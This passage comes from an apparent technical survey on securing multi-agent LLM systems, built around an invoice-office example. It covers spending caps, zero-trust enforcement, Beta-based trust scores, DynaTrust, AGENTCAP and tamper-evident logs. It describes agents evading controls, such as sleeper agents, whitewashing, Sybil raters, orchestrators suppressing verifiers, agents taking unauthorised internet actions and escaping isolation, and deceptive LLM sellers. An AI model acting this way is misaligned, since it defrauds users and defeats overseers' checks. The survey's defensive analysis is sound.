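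In the invoice office, judging each step separately by whether it can be reversed is slightly misleading. Anyone can restore a supplier's old bank details in a few seconds, but money sent to the new account in the meantime is gone. Changing the details should therefore be controlled as strictly as the transfer. Huang makes a similar point about agents that reach a forbidden result by another route, such as an agent that isn't allowed to send external email but might use a tool that causes another program to send one. He recommends writing rules about effects as well as particular tools.

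Approvals help only if the approver reads the requests carefully. Approving all forty payments at two minutes each would take the finance manager 80 minutes a day, and after a few weeks the manager would probably approve them without reading. Huang warns about this fatigue, as do Costa and colleagues. Approvals should therefore be saved for the few changes of bank details each year. The request should also come from the harness and show the old account, the new account and the document that the change is based on. If the orchestrator writes the request, the manager may approve what is described as a routine correction without learning that the account number has changed.

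Limits on an agent must be in place before it acts, because agents can act fast and human approval can't prevent an action that has already happened. Le Fil IA's *Les agents IA mettent à l'épreuve les limites de la sécurité* (2026), a French summary of an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes an experiment at Queen's University Belfast in which agents orchestrated deauthentication attacks, which force users or devices off a network. The attacks took only two to three seconds to launch.

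### The work that limits block

Caps also stop honest agents from doing unusual work. The European branch normally spends €4,800 a day, so a daily limit of €6,000 leaves €1,200 to spare. If the branch closes for two days, €9,600 of invoices pile up, and clearing them takes eight working days because new ones keep arriving. An annual insurance bill of €900 can't go through at all.

The finance manager will be tempted to raise the limits and may not lower them again. Huang calls this gradual loosening "autonomy creep". Teams grant narrow permissions at launch, find the approvals annoying, and after some months have an agent that can do far more than anyone agreed to. He recommends that someone re-approve the limits regularly. For the backlog, an exception that expires by itself would be even better. The manager could allow €15,000 for one day, and the old limit would return at midnight.

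Limits can also be too loose from the beginning. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) discusses a cybersecurity exercise that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times with several models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. These included an attempt to contribute malicious code to a public software project and a campaign to persuade a maintainer to approve such a change. None of the agents had to escape from the sandbox, which worked as built but allowed more than its designers had intended.

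### Who writes the rules

Somebody therefore has to write down what each task needs, which is the most laborious part of any cap. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote a separate policy for each of AgentDojo's four subjects (banking, travel, workplace chat and office work). For every tool, they listed the permitted purposes and, where necessary, the sensitive details and untrusted fields. They could see the tool descriptions and the users' tasks while writing the policies, which they froze before the tests. A company would have to write its policies without knowing what tasks its users will bring next month.

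Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built a program that checks a policy for mistakes before anyone uses it. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, it found that no agent could ever delete a customer's record, because one rule required the agent to have a second permission and another rule forbade it to hold both at once. Such a program can find rules that contradict each other, but it can't detect that somebody forgot to mark the payee as a sensitive detail.

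A model could write the policy instead, which would save much of the work. Progent, another team's system, does this at the start of a task, using the same model that runs the agent. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, it let through about as few attacks as AGENTCAP but completed fewer tasks. It completed 68.0% of tasks when there were no attacks, compared with 78.4% for AGENTCAP, and 59.6% under attack, compared with 74.9%. Its policies often allowed only the details that the model had expected, so legitimate calls with unexpected details failed.

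That result depends on when the attack happens. A model that writes the policy before reading any untrusted text can limit what it will do after an injection. But an attacker who has already replaced the model or poisoned its memory also writes the policy.

An otherwise strict design can have the same weakness. Huang proposes an "intent token" for each task that records the user's goal, the data and actions the task might need, a budget and an expiry time. Later checks reject any action outside the token's limits, even if the agent's role would allow it. But the orchestrator issues the token, so a compromised orchestrator could describe the day's task as "update supplier records and pay outstanding invoices", and every later check would enforce the wrong limits. The software that receives the finance manager's request should issue the token before the orchestrator sees the request, and the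 orchestrator should only be able to narrow the token's limits.

An office could avoid writing a new policy for every task. Most days are alike, so the finance manager could choose between two prepared policies, one for ordinary payments and one for a change of bank details. Someone would write each policy once and review it occasionally. The manager would handle anything else personally, which is slow but should be rare enough to be acceptable.

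### The most trusted program in the office

All of these caps move trust from the orchestrator to the software that enforces them. Security engineers call this approach zero trust. ISACA's *Preparing Zero Trust for AI Disruption*, citing the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it as a shift from static defences around a network to continual protection of users, assets and resources. In a zero-trust system, the program that allows or refuses each request is called the policy enforcement point. AGENTCAP's gate and a harness that checks payments against a daily limit are both examples.

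The name "zero trust" is a little misleading, since somebody still has to trust the enforcement point. Le Fil IA raises this objection and questions whether anyone can rely on the policies it applies. It adds that checking every request in real time uses a lot of computing power, and that a system with only one layer of trust can fail completely if that layer fails.

A small, conventional program can be easier to trust than a model. A program that compares a payment with €500 gives the same answer every time, and a persuasive email can't change that answer. An engineer can read the whole comparison and test it at €499.99, €500 and €500.01, but nobody can test a model against every sentence a fraudster might write. Huang draws on principles that the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, including keeping security mechanisms simple, refusing by default and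 checking every access. Jing and colleagues find a similar tendency in recent research on agents, where several designs separate the part that plans from the part that acts and enforce the boundary in the system's structure instead of in its prompts.

The checks also seem to add little delay. In AGENTCAP, issuing a token took about 0.07 milliseconds and verifying a chain of three handovers took about 0.15 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model needs to write its request. Checks take longer when they require another model or a person.

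The doubts about reliability are harder to answer. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's guarantee holds only if nobody can forge the gate's signatures or reach a tool without going through the gate. If the payments agent can run code and read a file containing the bank's password, it can make payments without using the gate. Agents may also attack the enforcement software directly. Bhushan contrasts the UK tests with an incident that OpenAI reported in August 2026, in which models under evaluation got round their isolation controls by exploiting shared infrastructure and gained access to other companies' systems. A small program is easier to protect, but it depends on a larger system that includes the computer, network and stored keys.

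The program also depends on accurate information. If someone has added a fraudster to the approved list, correctly checking a payment against that list won't stop the fraudster from being paid. As the rules grow to include purposes, prerequisites, sources and forbidden combinations, the policy becomes harder to understand than the code that enforces it. A simple daily limit may therefore be more dependable than a sophisticated policy that in theory allows less harm.

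The invoice office can set the €6,000 limit both in its own harness and at the bank, so that an orchestrator that got around the harness would still be held to the bank's limit. The second limit adds little, however, if one administrator's password is enough to change both.

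## Deriving trust from observed behaviour

Caps limit how much a compromised agent can take, but they don't reveal that it is compromised. An orchestrator that steals €500 a day within its limits can continue until somebody notices. Some systems therefore record each agent's conduct, calculate a trust score from the record, and withdraw permissions when the score falls too low. Unlike a role table, the score can change while the system runs. The main difficulty is recognising bad acts, which something else must do before the score can reflect them.

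### Counting good and bad acts

Most of these scores build on the Beta reputation system, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002. It assumes that an agent acts well with a fixed but unknown probability θ, and that at the start every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. An agent with g good acts and b bad ones produces that record with a probability proportional to θᵍ(1 − θ)ᵇ. By Bayes' rule, the same expression gives the relative likelihood of each value of θ once the record is known. Statisticians call this curve Beta(g + 1, b + 1). The trust score T is its average, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

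An agent's trust score T can be calculated from its record of g good and b bad interactions. Suppose the agent behaves well with the same probability θ in each interaction, independently of the others, and that every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any interactions are observed. The trust score is then the expected value of θ given the record, T = ∫ θ · θᵍ(1 − θ)ᵇ dθ / ∫ θᵍ(1 − θ)ᵇ dθ = (g + 1) / (g + b + 2), where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

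The last step uses the standard result that ∫ θˣ(1 − θ)ʸ dθ equals x! y! / (x + y + 1)!. An agent with no record scores 0.5. If the mail reader has made eight accurate reports and two wrong ones, it scores 9/12, or 0.75. That is a little below its raw success rate of 0.8, because ten reports are not much evidence.

The formula does not account for the order of events. An agent with 200 good acts followed by five bad ones scores 201/207, or 0.97, the same as if the five had been spread over the whole period. That is correct if θ never changes. But if an attacker took over the agent this morning, θ has changed, and the earlier good acts still keep the score high.

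### Penalties, forgetting and separate records

A common remedy is to count each bad act several times. Suppose an agent acts well a share r of the time, and each bad act counts w times. In the long run, the good count grows in proportion to r and the weighted bad count in proportion to w(1 − r), so the score settles at

T = r / (r + w(1 − r)).

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* calculates that an agent that is right 90% of the time scores 0.75 with a penalty of 3. With a penalty of 20, it would score 0.31. The score then no longer estimates reliability, and a false accusation lowers an honest agent's score as much as a true one lowers a dishonest agent's. If the system isolated agents that scored below 0.3, a penalty of 20 would eventually remove an honest agent whose work passed inspection 89% of the time.

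Trust models can also give less weight to old evidence. A sliding window keeps only the most recent acts, while a forgetting factor multiplies the existing counts by a number slightly below 1 each time a new act arrives. With a factor of 0.985, past good conduct counts for at most about 67 acts, however long the agent has behaved well. Lygizou and Kalles (2025), in *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems*, object that agents change at different speeds and times, so no fixed rate of forgetting suits them all. A congested network or a failing device can also make an agent perform worse without any malice.

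An agent may also deserve trust in one subject and not in another. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes software that decides what to store when two agents write conflicting claims into a shared memory. The software compares how recent each claim is, how good the evidence is, and how often the agent has been right in that subject. It keeps a separate record for each subject, so an agent new to a subject starts with a score of 0.5, whatever it has achieved elsewhere.

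For high-stakes decisions, they replace the success rate with its Wilson lower bound, the bottom of a 95% confidence interval. If p is the share of correct claims among n, and z is 1.96, the bound is

T = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

An agent with 9 correct claims out of 10 scores 0.60, one with 90 out of 100 scores 0.83, and one with 900 out of 1,000 scores 0.88. An agent with a single correct claim scores only 0.21, so a perfect record earns little trust when it is short.

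When an agent does no work, its score moves back towards 0.5, covering half the remaining distance every 30 days. After 60 days, a score of 0.9 falls to 0.6 and a score of 0.1 rises to 0.4, so a dishonest agent can improve its score just by waiting. Jlassi and colleagues count only outcomes judged by something outside the agent, and ignore the agent's stated confidence. In a synthetic test where no agent tried to exploit the scores, adding the trust records raised the share of correct decisions from 63% to 69% and the share of conflicts the software settled from 33% to 58%.

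### DynaTrust

A sleeper agent behaves well until a trigger or an opportunity arrives, and gains trust in the meantime. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, designed a defence against such agents. Every agent starts with a score of 1.0, and the software handles the instructions that agents send one another in these steps:

1. A small model, the Fast Auditor, reads each instruction and lets it through if it is confident that the instruction is harmless.
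2. Doubtful and harmful-looking instructions go to a jury. The software chooses agents whose roles fit the subject and whose own trust is high enough. Each juror gives a risk score and a confidence level, both from 0 to 1, and a risk above 0.85 counts as a vote that the instruction is harmful.
3. The software weights each vote by the juror's trust multiplied by its confidence, and uses the weighted share of "harmful" votes to pass or block the instruction.
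4. It updates the acting agent's Beta counts. A safe result adds c to the good count, where c is larger for critical tasks, and an unsafe result adds c times a large penalty to the bad count.
5. If the agent's score falls below 0.3, the software starts a replacement with the same role but none of the old memory, then cuts all the old agent's connections.

The weighting can let one juror outvote the others. If three jurors have trust scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and confidence levels of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, their votes weigh 0.81, 0.40 and 0.30, so the first juror outweighs the other two together. A sleeper agent with a good record and high confidence would have the same advantage.

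Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on teams of agents that write code, using four frameworks and five models. They mixed ordinary programming problems with harmful requests at a ratio of five to one, and made some of the coding agents sleepers. DynaTrust stopped 92.4% of the attacks on average, excluding those that the underlying model refused by itself. AgentShield, an earlier auditing system, stopped 48.7%. Li and colleagues report the improvement as 41.7%, although the averages differ by 43.7 percentage points. They also report a success rate above 86% in every case, but the rate was 85.4% for DeepSeek-V3 on AutoGen, one of the 20 combinations.

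DynaTrust's low rate of false alarms is at least as important. It flagged 2.2% of harmless tasks, and the teams completed 84.9% of their ordinary work, compared with 85.4% without a defence. A stricter version that isolated an agent after a single failed check stopped slightly more attacks (94.8%), but it flagged 15.3% of harmless tasks and cut completed work to 66.5%.

The researchers also switched off parts of the system. The averages below come from their results for the 20 combinations.

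| Parts in use | Attacks stopped | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor alone | 7% | 1% |
| Jury alone | 41% | 15% |
| Everything except the changing trust score | 80% | 7% |
| Whole system | 92% | 2% |

Most of the protection therefore comes from judging each instruction as it arrives. The trust history is useful but contributes less than the system's name suggests, adding about twelve percentage points and removing most of the remaining false alarms.

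In a longer trial of 100 turns with 20 attacks, a coding agent mixed harmful acts with ordinary work. Its score dropped at turns 7 and 34 and partly recovered each time. The software isolated it only at turn 69, when the score reached 0.226. The replacement had a score of about 0.95 almost immediately. Replacing the agent works well if the fault was in the old agent's memory, which the replacement doesn't inherit. If someone had tampered with the model itself, the replacement would have the same fault but no record of harmful acts.

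### Trust-Gated Capability Control

An agent can be polite and cooperative while its facts are wrong, and a single score may hide this. *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, by Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, gives each agent five scores, called layers, which cover whether its claims are reliable (the epistemic layer), whether it cooperates, whether it keeps to its role, how it deals with others, and whether it follows the organisation's rules. Each is a Beta score with a forgetting factor and a penalty.

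The layers depend on one another, so a low score in one lowers the scores of the layers that depend on it. If layer ℓ depends on layer k with strength C, and Tₖ is the score of layer k, the software multiplies the score of layer ℓ by 1 − C(1 − Tₖ). Suppose an agent scores 0.8 for behaviour but only 0.125 for reliable claims, and C is 0.8. Its usable behaviour score is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.875), or 0.24.

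The software then combines the five results into one score that stays close to the lowest of them. In the strictest setting, the score equals the lowest result. In the setting that the researchers simulated, with equal weights, it can be at most 1.31 times the lowest result. An agent keeps a permission only while the combined score and the result for any layer that the permission specifically requires are above their thresholds. The software repeats this check at every step, so an agent can lose a permission in the middle of a task.

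The evidence is a simulation of one agent, with random numbers in place of a language model. All five layers were about 90% reliable until step 80, when the reliability of the agent's claims dropped to 30%. The agent still behaved agreeably 93% of the time. Over 400 runs, the software revoked the agent's high-risk permission an average of 3.1 steps after the drop. A gate based only on behaviour would never have revoked it.

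That speed may be due more to the threshold than to the method. With the simulation's settings, the epistemic score alone would need ten or more steps to fall from 0.75 to the threshold of 0.55. The combined score was therefore probably close to the threshold before the attack began, and an honest agent with a run of bad luck might lose its permissions too. The reported results don't include a rate of wrongful revocation. The simulation also assumes there is a way to check at each step whether the agent's claims are reliable, and building that check is most of the work of applying the method to a real agent.

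### How many bad acts each rule allows

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao use a simpler rule for the trust score in AGENTCAP. An agent's score t starts at 0.8, rises to t + 0.01(1 − t) after a normal outcome, and falls to 0.7t after an anomalous one. The gate counts as anomalous its own refusals and any completed action that the surrounding system reports as suspicious.

Suppose an agent performs 200 good acts and then only harmful ones. Its plain Beta score after n bad acts is 201/(202 + n), which takes 469 bad acts to fall below 0.3. With a penalty of 20 per bad act, the score is 201/(202 + 20n), and 24 bad acts are enough. Under AGENTCAP's rule, the 200 good acts raise the score only from 0.8 to 0.973, and four bad acts then lower it to 0.681, 0.477, 0.334 and finally 0.234. The table adds a rule with the penalty and forgetting factor from the Trust-Gated Capability Control simulation, and two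 other starting points.

| Rule | Bad acts needed with no record | After 200 good acts | After 2,000 good acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Beta | 2 | 469 | 4,669 |
| Beta with penalty 20 | 1 | 24 | 234 |
| Beta with penalty 3 and forgetting factor 0.985 | 1 | 37 | 39 |
| AGENTCAP's rule | 3 | 4 | 4 |

A penalty makes the score fall faster, but the attacker can still commit more bad acts by first doing more good ones. Forgetting limits how many bad acts good conduct can offset, and so does AGENTCAP's rule, because its score can't rise above 1. If each bad act in the invoice office were a fraudulent $4,400 transfer, the four rules would allow losses of about $2.1 million, $106,000, $163,000 and $18,000 after 200 good acts.

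None of them stops the first harmful act, and a patient attacker may need only one, such as a transfer of $88,000. A good record should therefore never raise an agent's spending limit. The system can safely use the record to decide how quickly to return an agent to its normal limit after a false alarm.

Strict rules can block a legitimate agent after a false alarm. AGENTCAP's example policy for a bank requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. One anomaly lowers a new agent's score to 0.56, so it can't pay anybody until 79 normal outcomes bring the score back to 0.8. If it tries to pay before then, the gate refuses because the score is too low, and the refusal counts as another anomaly. Taken literally, the rules would let one false alarm and two legitimate retries lower a payments agent's score to 0.274, at which point AGENTCAP revokes all its permissions.

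Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of starting score, decay, recovery and thresholds. Depending on the settings, it took between one and ten anomalies to shut an agent out. The one legitimate request in each trial always went through, but that is little evidence of how an agent would fare over a week of ordinary work with occasional false alarms.

### Who decides that an act was bad

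These calculations all start from acts that somebody has already sorted into good and bad. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give this job to a language model that acts as a judge. Several agents answer the same question, and a coordinator combines their answers, giving more weight to agents with higher credibility. The judge rates the final answer from −1 to 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. The update is

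new credibility = old credibility × (1 + η × contribution × rating),

where η sets the speed of learning. If η is 0.2, an agent with credibility 0.5 that contributed 0.6 of a completely wrong answer drops to 0.5 × (1 − 0.12), or 0.44. An agent that had little influence on the answer loses almost nothing.

The main tests used teams of five small models, with a majority of three attackers that deliberately inserted mistakes. Credibility scores raised accuracy in nearly every combination of model and task. On school maths problems, for example, the accuracy of a team running Llama 3.2 rose from 23% to 43% when the agents passed messages along a chain ordered by credibility. A plain majority vote still did better on those problems, partly because the attackers sometimes switched to the right answer.

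The results depended heavily on the judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with a small Llama model, their best team's accuracy on the maths problems fell by 54%. On programming tasks, even GPT-4o mini judged badly, and teams with credibility scores did no better than a single agent. The researchers note that a judge good enough to fix this might as well do the task itself. This applies less to an invoice office, where checking an account against the supplier's record takes much less skill than running the office.

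For many acts, nobody knows in time whether the act was good. If the orchestrator pays an account that the ledger agent recorded yesterday, the payment passes every check. The supplier complains a month later. By then the payment has counted as a good act for 22 working days and helped raise the score of the agent that ordered it.

### Waiting and alternating

Some agents exploit a score that updates slowly, without anyone telling them to. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated an online market in which GPT-4o agents bought and sold goods. Sellers knew the quality of their goods, but buyers saw only the advertised quality and the seller's ratings. New ratings could take several rounds to appear. When ratings were the only restraint, the sellers began to misrepresent their goods. Human sellers do the same. Lei and colleagues cite a study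 in which negative feedback for eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left the site.

Their remedy is a deposit that a seller stakes on a claim about quality and loses if the buyer shows that the claim was false. If the deposit is larger than the gain from cheating, a single lie loses the seller money, however good its record is. This addresses the first harmful act, which no trust score does. But it works only if the agent's owner can lose money and the buyer can establish the truth soon afterwards. The invoice office's own orchestrator has nothing to stake, but an outside agent's publisher could put up a deposit.

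An agent can also alternate between good and bad conduct. With a penalty of 20 and a cut-off of 0.3, it can misbehave in about one act out of ten indefinitely, because its score settles just above the cut-off. In the simulations of *DART* (2026), a reputation system for agents that share out tasks, three malicious agents began to attack around round 30. The system removed one at round 32, after its score fell from 0.50 to 0.057 in two rounds. The other two did honest work between attacks, and the system removed them only at rounds 41 and 50. Together, the three received 12.4% of all tasks in the first 50 rounds. Separate checks on the finished work caught more than 99% of the corrupted results, which prevented most of the damage.

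*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise assesses an agent's current behaviour as well as its record. In the tests, ten agents answer the same question, and three of them are malicious. The software compares the answers, uses a small model to check them for errors, and looks for signs of manipulation. An agent with an excellent record can therefore lose its influence on the first question it lies about. Against agents that first earned a good reputation and then attacked, MiniRep beat the best of seven other methods in five of eight programming tests and tied in two. The gains were only one to three percentage points, since the other methods already scored around 80%. On maths, its accuracy averaged 62% across all the attacks, compared with 54% for the plain Beta score.

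### New identities and borrowed reputations

An agent with a bad record can discard it by returning under another name, which is known as whitewashing. The usual defence is to distrust newcomers until they have proved themselves. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes this as making them "pay their dues", and counts it as a loss to society because honest newcomers are distrusted too. How much newcomers must prove depends on the system's starting score. DynaTrust starts them at 1.0, which leaves them nothing to prove, so a new identity there is worth more than any real record.

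If identities are free, one attacker can also use many at once, which is called a Sybil attack. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). *AGNT2* (2026) proposes a minimum deposit for each identity, so an attacker with 100 false agents would have to tie up 100 deposits. The paper concedes that this does little against an attacker as rich as a state.

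A company that runs its own agents can avoid much of this, because its harness assigns their names. The problem remains if the orchestrator is allowed to create subagents, because it could replace a subagent whose score had fallen with a new one that has the same instructions and a clean record. The harness could prevent this by starting each new subagent with the score of the last one in that role, or by deducting points from the orchestrator for its subagents' violations, as KYA does.

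Reputation can leak between subjects as well. An agent may have little experience of a task, so some systems borrow evidence from related ones. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied this with the published results of 14 agents on everyday computer tasks. Suppose an attacker has B perfect results in note-taking and none in phone tasks, and the system gives borrowed evidence a weight of 0.1. The estimate for phone tasks is

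(0.1 × B × 1) / (0.1 × B) = 1.

The weight and the number of results both cancel out of the score, so one easy success in note-taking gives the attacker a perfect score for phone tasks, and the orchestrator sends it all of them. The skill of the agent chosen for phone tasks was then 0.94 below that of the best one available, on a scale from 0 to 1. Limits on borrowing didn't help, because they cancel in the same way. A rule against borrowing for any agent with no direct experience of the task did work, although an attacker can get round it, at some disadvantage to itself, by first attempting a few such tasks and failing. Jlassi and colleagues avoid borrowing altogether by keeping separate records, which is safer but leaves every agent a beginner in each new subject.

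A correctly calculated Beta score would not have made this mistake, since its starting counts keep one success from producing a perfect score.

### Dishonest raters

An attacker can manipulate scores based on other agents' opinions by supplying those opinions. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined ERC-8004, a public registry where anyone can list or rate an agent, on three blockchains. The registry had more than 170,000 agents by May 2026. They flagged between 59% and 91% of the reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as false identities working together. Without those reviewers' ratings, 16% of the rated agents on one blockchain and 87% on another had no valid feedback left. The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can do so from a new address. The median cost of faking or ruining a reputation ranged from about a quarter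 of a cent to five and a half cents.

Ratings are harder to fake if they have to pass through somebody the user trusts. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates sellers by following payments outward from a buyer's trusted contacts, so a thousand false buyers who pay only one another have no effect on the ratings. In simulated attacks on the accounts of 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of those buyers' total spending. The researchers estimate that this is about 23 times harder than manipulating a standard method that compares buyers with similar tastes.

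Inside one company, the raters are more likely to be jurors and checkers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that DynaTrust fails if a coordinated group of malicious agents dominates the jury for a subject. Agents that run on the same model can have much the same effect without coordinating. MiniRep limits the combined influence of such a group, so five copies of one model don't count as five independent raters.

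### The orchestrator's record

An orchestrator acts by giving instructions, so the harm appears in what other agents do. In AGENTCAP, a refused payment lowers the score of the agent that asked to make it, which is never the orchestrator. If the orchestrator repeatedly ordered the payments agent to attempt forbidden transfers, the payments agent would lose its permissions and the orchestrator's score would not change. A compromised orchestrator could use this to remove a subagent that kept objecting.

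DynaTrust is better suited to this case because it audits the messages between agents, so it could score the orchestrator on its orders. But the auditor and the jury look for instructions that seem harmful, and a large theft split into ordinary payments contains no such instructions. To detect the theft, the jurors would need the whole plan and an independent view of the supplier's records. MiniRep's method of comparing agents' answers to the same maths question doesn't help either, because only one agent plans the office's day.

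The orchestrator also accumulates good acts faster than any other agent. It handles forty invoices a day and gives at least three orders for each (read, check and pay). That is at least 120 good acts a day, so it reaches 2,000 within about 17 working days. It could get there faster by splitting each job into smaller steps. Under the plain Beta score, it would then take 4,669 bad orders to bring its score below 0.3. A fairer count would score each invoice once, after the supplier confirms that the money has arrived.

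Much of the evidence also passes through the orchestrator. If the system treats a task as successful because the orchestrator marked it complete, the orchestrator is rating itself and its subagents. Evidence about the orchestrator therefore has to come from records it can't edit. Trust laundering also works on reputations. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes attackers who steer an agent with a high reputation through the output of one with a low reputation. Both scores are accurate, but the system applies the high score to behaviour that the low-reputation agent's output caused.

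The published tests hardly touch these problems.

| System | Attacker in the tests | Part that the design takes to be honest |
|---|---|---|
| DynaTrust | Coding agents | Most of the jury |
| Credibility scoring | Up to four of five agents answering a question | The coordinator and the judge |
| MiniRep | Three of ten agents answering a question | The software that combines the answers |
| Trust-Gated Capability Control | One simulated agent with no particular role | The checks on each layer |
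| AGENTCAP's trust score | An agent with repeated anomalies | The gate, the policy and the labels for outcomes |

None of the five was tested with the orchestrator as the attacker. In credibility scoring, the coordinator that combines the answers is explicitly trusted, and in Xia and Wang's study the orchestrator decides whom to trust. *SGTO-MAS* (2026) does score planners, tool users and checkers against separate expectations, which suits an orchestrator better than a single standard. DynaTrust's 92.4% measures how well a team can deal with a bad coder, so the same figure should not be expected for a bad orchestrator.

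Isolation is also a much more drastic step for an orchestrator. If the ledger agent's score falls below 0.3, the office can start another and repeat a few checks, but isolating the orchestrator at the same threshold leaves no agent to assign work. A replacement without the old memory will have no record of which of the day's invoices the office has already paid, and it may pay some twice. Keeping the old memory risks keeping whatever corrupted it, so the harness would have to rebuild the state of the work from the bank's records and its own log.

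That drawback gives operators a reason to set the orchestrator's threshold lower than everyone else's, even though its reach calls for a higher one. The same drawback makes a false accusation more damaging, and a compromised mail reader could cause one under KYA's rule. Reducing the orchestrator's authority in stages would limit both problems. AGENTCAP already withdraws the power to change things before everything else. In the invoice office, a first drop in the orchestrator's score could leave it able to read, to check, and to pay small amounts to existing suppliers, while every other payment waited for the finance manager.

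## Checking the orchestrator from outside

Reducing an orchestrator's authority in stages works only if someone notices that its behavior has changed. A daily limit requires a correct total of the day's payments, and a trust score requires a correct record of good and bad actions. In the invoice office, the harness and the finance manager need to get this information without relying on the orchestrator to pass it on.

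### A log that no agent can edit

The harness can record every message and tool call as it happens. For each payment, it should keep the finance manager's request, the original invoice, every order and report, and the bank's reply. If the orchestrator tells the payments agent that the ledger agent has confirmed an account, a simple program can check the log for the ledger agent's own message.

An attacker might break into the computer that stores the log. A common protection is a hash chain, which uses a function H that turns any text into a short code in such a way that nobody can find a second text with the same code. For each entry Lₖ, the harness stores

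hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, Lₖ).

Each code depends on the one before, so changing Monday's entry changes every later code. An attacker with full control of the log could recalculate them all. But if the harness also sends the latest code to the finance manager's phone every hour, any change to entries more than an hour old would produce codes that don't match those on the phone.

Even a perfect log records only what the agents did. To check whether an account on file is genuine, an auditor would have to find the log entry for its addition and look for the document that justified the change.

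### The original request and a direct line

The harness can also give each subagent the finance manager's request word for word, alongside the orchestrator's order. If the request is to pay invoices into accounts already on file, the ledger agent can see that an order to change bank details falls outside it. This could also help when an orchestrator splits a harmful job into harmless-looking steps, because the subagent can compare the steps with the request. A vague request, such as "clear the queue by Friday", helps much less because it covers almost any payment. The subagent's model must also be willing to refuse.

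In the office's current design, a ledger agent that notices a strange account can report it only to the orchestrator, which may have arranged it. A direct channel would let the ledger agent alert the finance manager. The harness, rather than the reporting agent, should fill in the account number, the amount and the original invoice. Otherwise a compromised mail reader could use the channel to send the manager persuasive lies, for example that the ledger agent is faulty and needs to be switched off.

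The manager's order to stop payments should likewise go straight to the harness. The five o'clock summary should include a list of transfers taken directly from the bank, where four payments a day to the same paper supplier would stand out. This is probably the cheapest improvement the office could make, since it needs no additional model.

### Whether an orchestrator can suppress a check

The office could also appoint verifiers that the orchestrator neither chooses nor instructs. *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (ElBendary, 2026) proposes a design in which every operation has a written contract stating what must be true before and after it. One agent, the actor, carries out the operation, and a separate verifier checks it against the contract. Each verifier handles one contract, which the system identifies by its hash. Ordinary software, not a language model,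 checks structure, such as whether the contract is the right one and whether a step is missing.

ElBendary argues that a compromised orchestrator in such a system can neither verify its own actions nor suppress the result of a check. The argument goes through what it might try:

- **Verifying itself.** The design classes the orchestrator as an actor, and no agent may be both actor and verifier.
- **Replacing the verifier.** If the new verifier uses a different contract, the hash doesn't match and the software alerts a person. If it uses the same contract and checks it properly, it does the same job as the old one, so the orchestrator gains nothing.
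- **Skipping the check.** Every check leaves an entry in the log, so later verifiers can find the gap.

The argument assumes that the roles really are separate and that no agent, including the orchestrator, can tamper with the log. ElBendary acknowledges that the point about skipped checks fails without such a log. The argument reasons about a design and is not a formal proof, and ElBendary leaves testing on a working system to future research.

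The hash identifies the contract, not the program that checks it, so an orchestrator able to install software could install a verifier that presents the right hash and approves everything. ElBendary's design rules this out by requiring verifiers to follow the rules and by tracing each one to a responsible person or company. The protection therefore depends on who may install verifiers, and the orchestrator in the invoice office must never be allowed to do so.

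The harness should block any transfer until the log contains the result of the check, because discovering afterwards that the result is missing would not stop the payment.

A verifier also enforces only what the contract requires. ElBendary separates structure from meaning and does not guarantee meaning. If the contract requires the account to match the supplier's record, a false account already on the record passes. A contract that also required the finance manager to phone the supplier before any change to the record would probably have stopped the fraud a step earlier.

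### Evidence gathered after the act

Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, built a system of this general kind, EvidenceNet, for agents that configure computer networks. The agents plan and make changes but can't declare their own success. After a change, ordinary software queries the routers named in a checklist that somebody wrote beforehand, and records the source, the command, the time and the full answer. Any later change makes all earlier evidence out of date. The system accepts a job as finished only if every item of evidence is present, current and satisfactory, and a verifier model agrees.

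EvidenceNet correctly judged all 45 replayed jobs, 32 of which had really succeeded. In 27 further tests, the evidence looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, had been swapped for another record, or was out of date. EvidenceNet rejected all 27, while a method that checked only the content of the evidence accepted them all.

The verifier model contributed much less. The researchers prepared 24 sets of evidence with visible defects that the software's rules didn't cover, such as an observation contradicted by a later one. Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, each checked every set three times and accepted it every time. A small program rejected all 24, though it was written to catch those particular defects. The result is still discouraging for anyone who plans to make a model the final check.

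EvidenceNet assumes an honest orchestrator, which is less of a weakness than it sounds because its orchestrator is ordinary software, much like the invoice office's harness. The work is planned by a separate language model, called the coordinator, which EvidenceNet treats as untrusted. However, the design relies on the routers to report their state truthfully. Zhang and colleagues point out that signatures wouldn't remove this reliance, because they prove who issued a message but can't prove that the issuer told the truth.

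### The Byzantine generals

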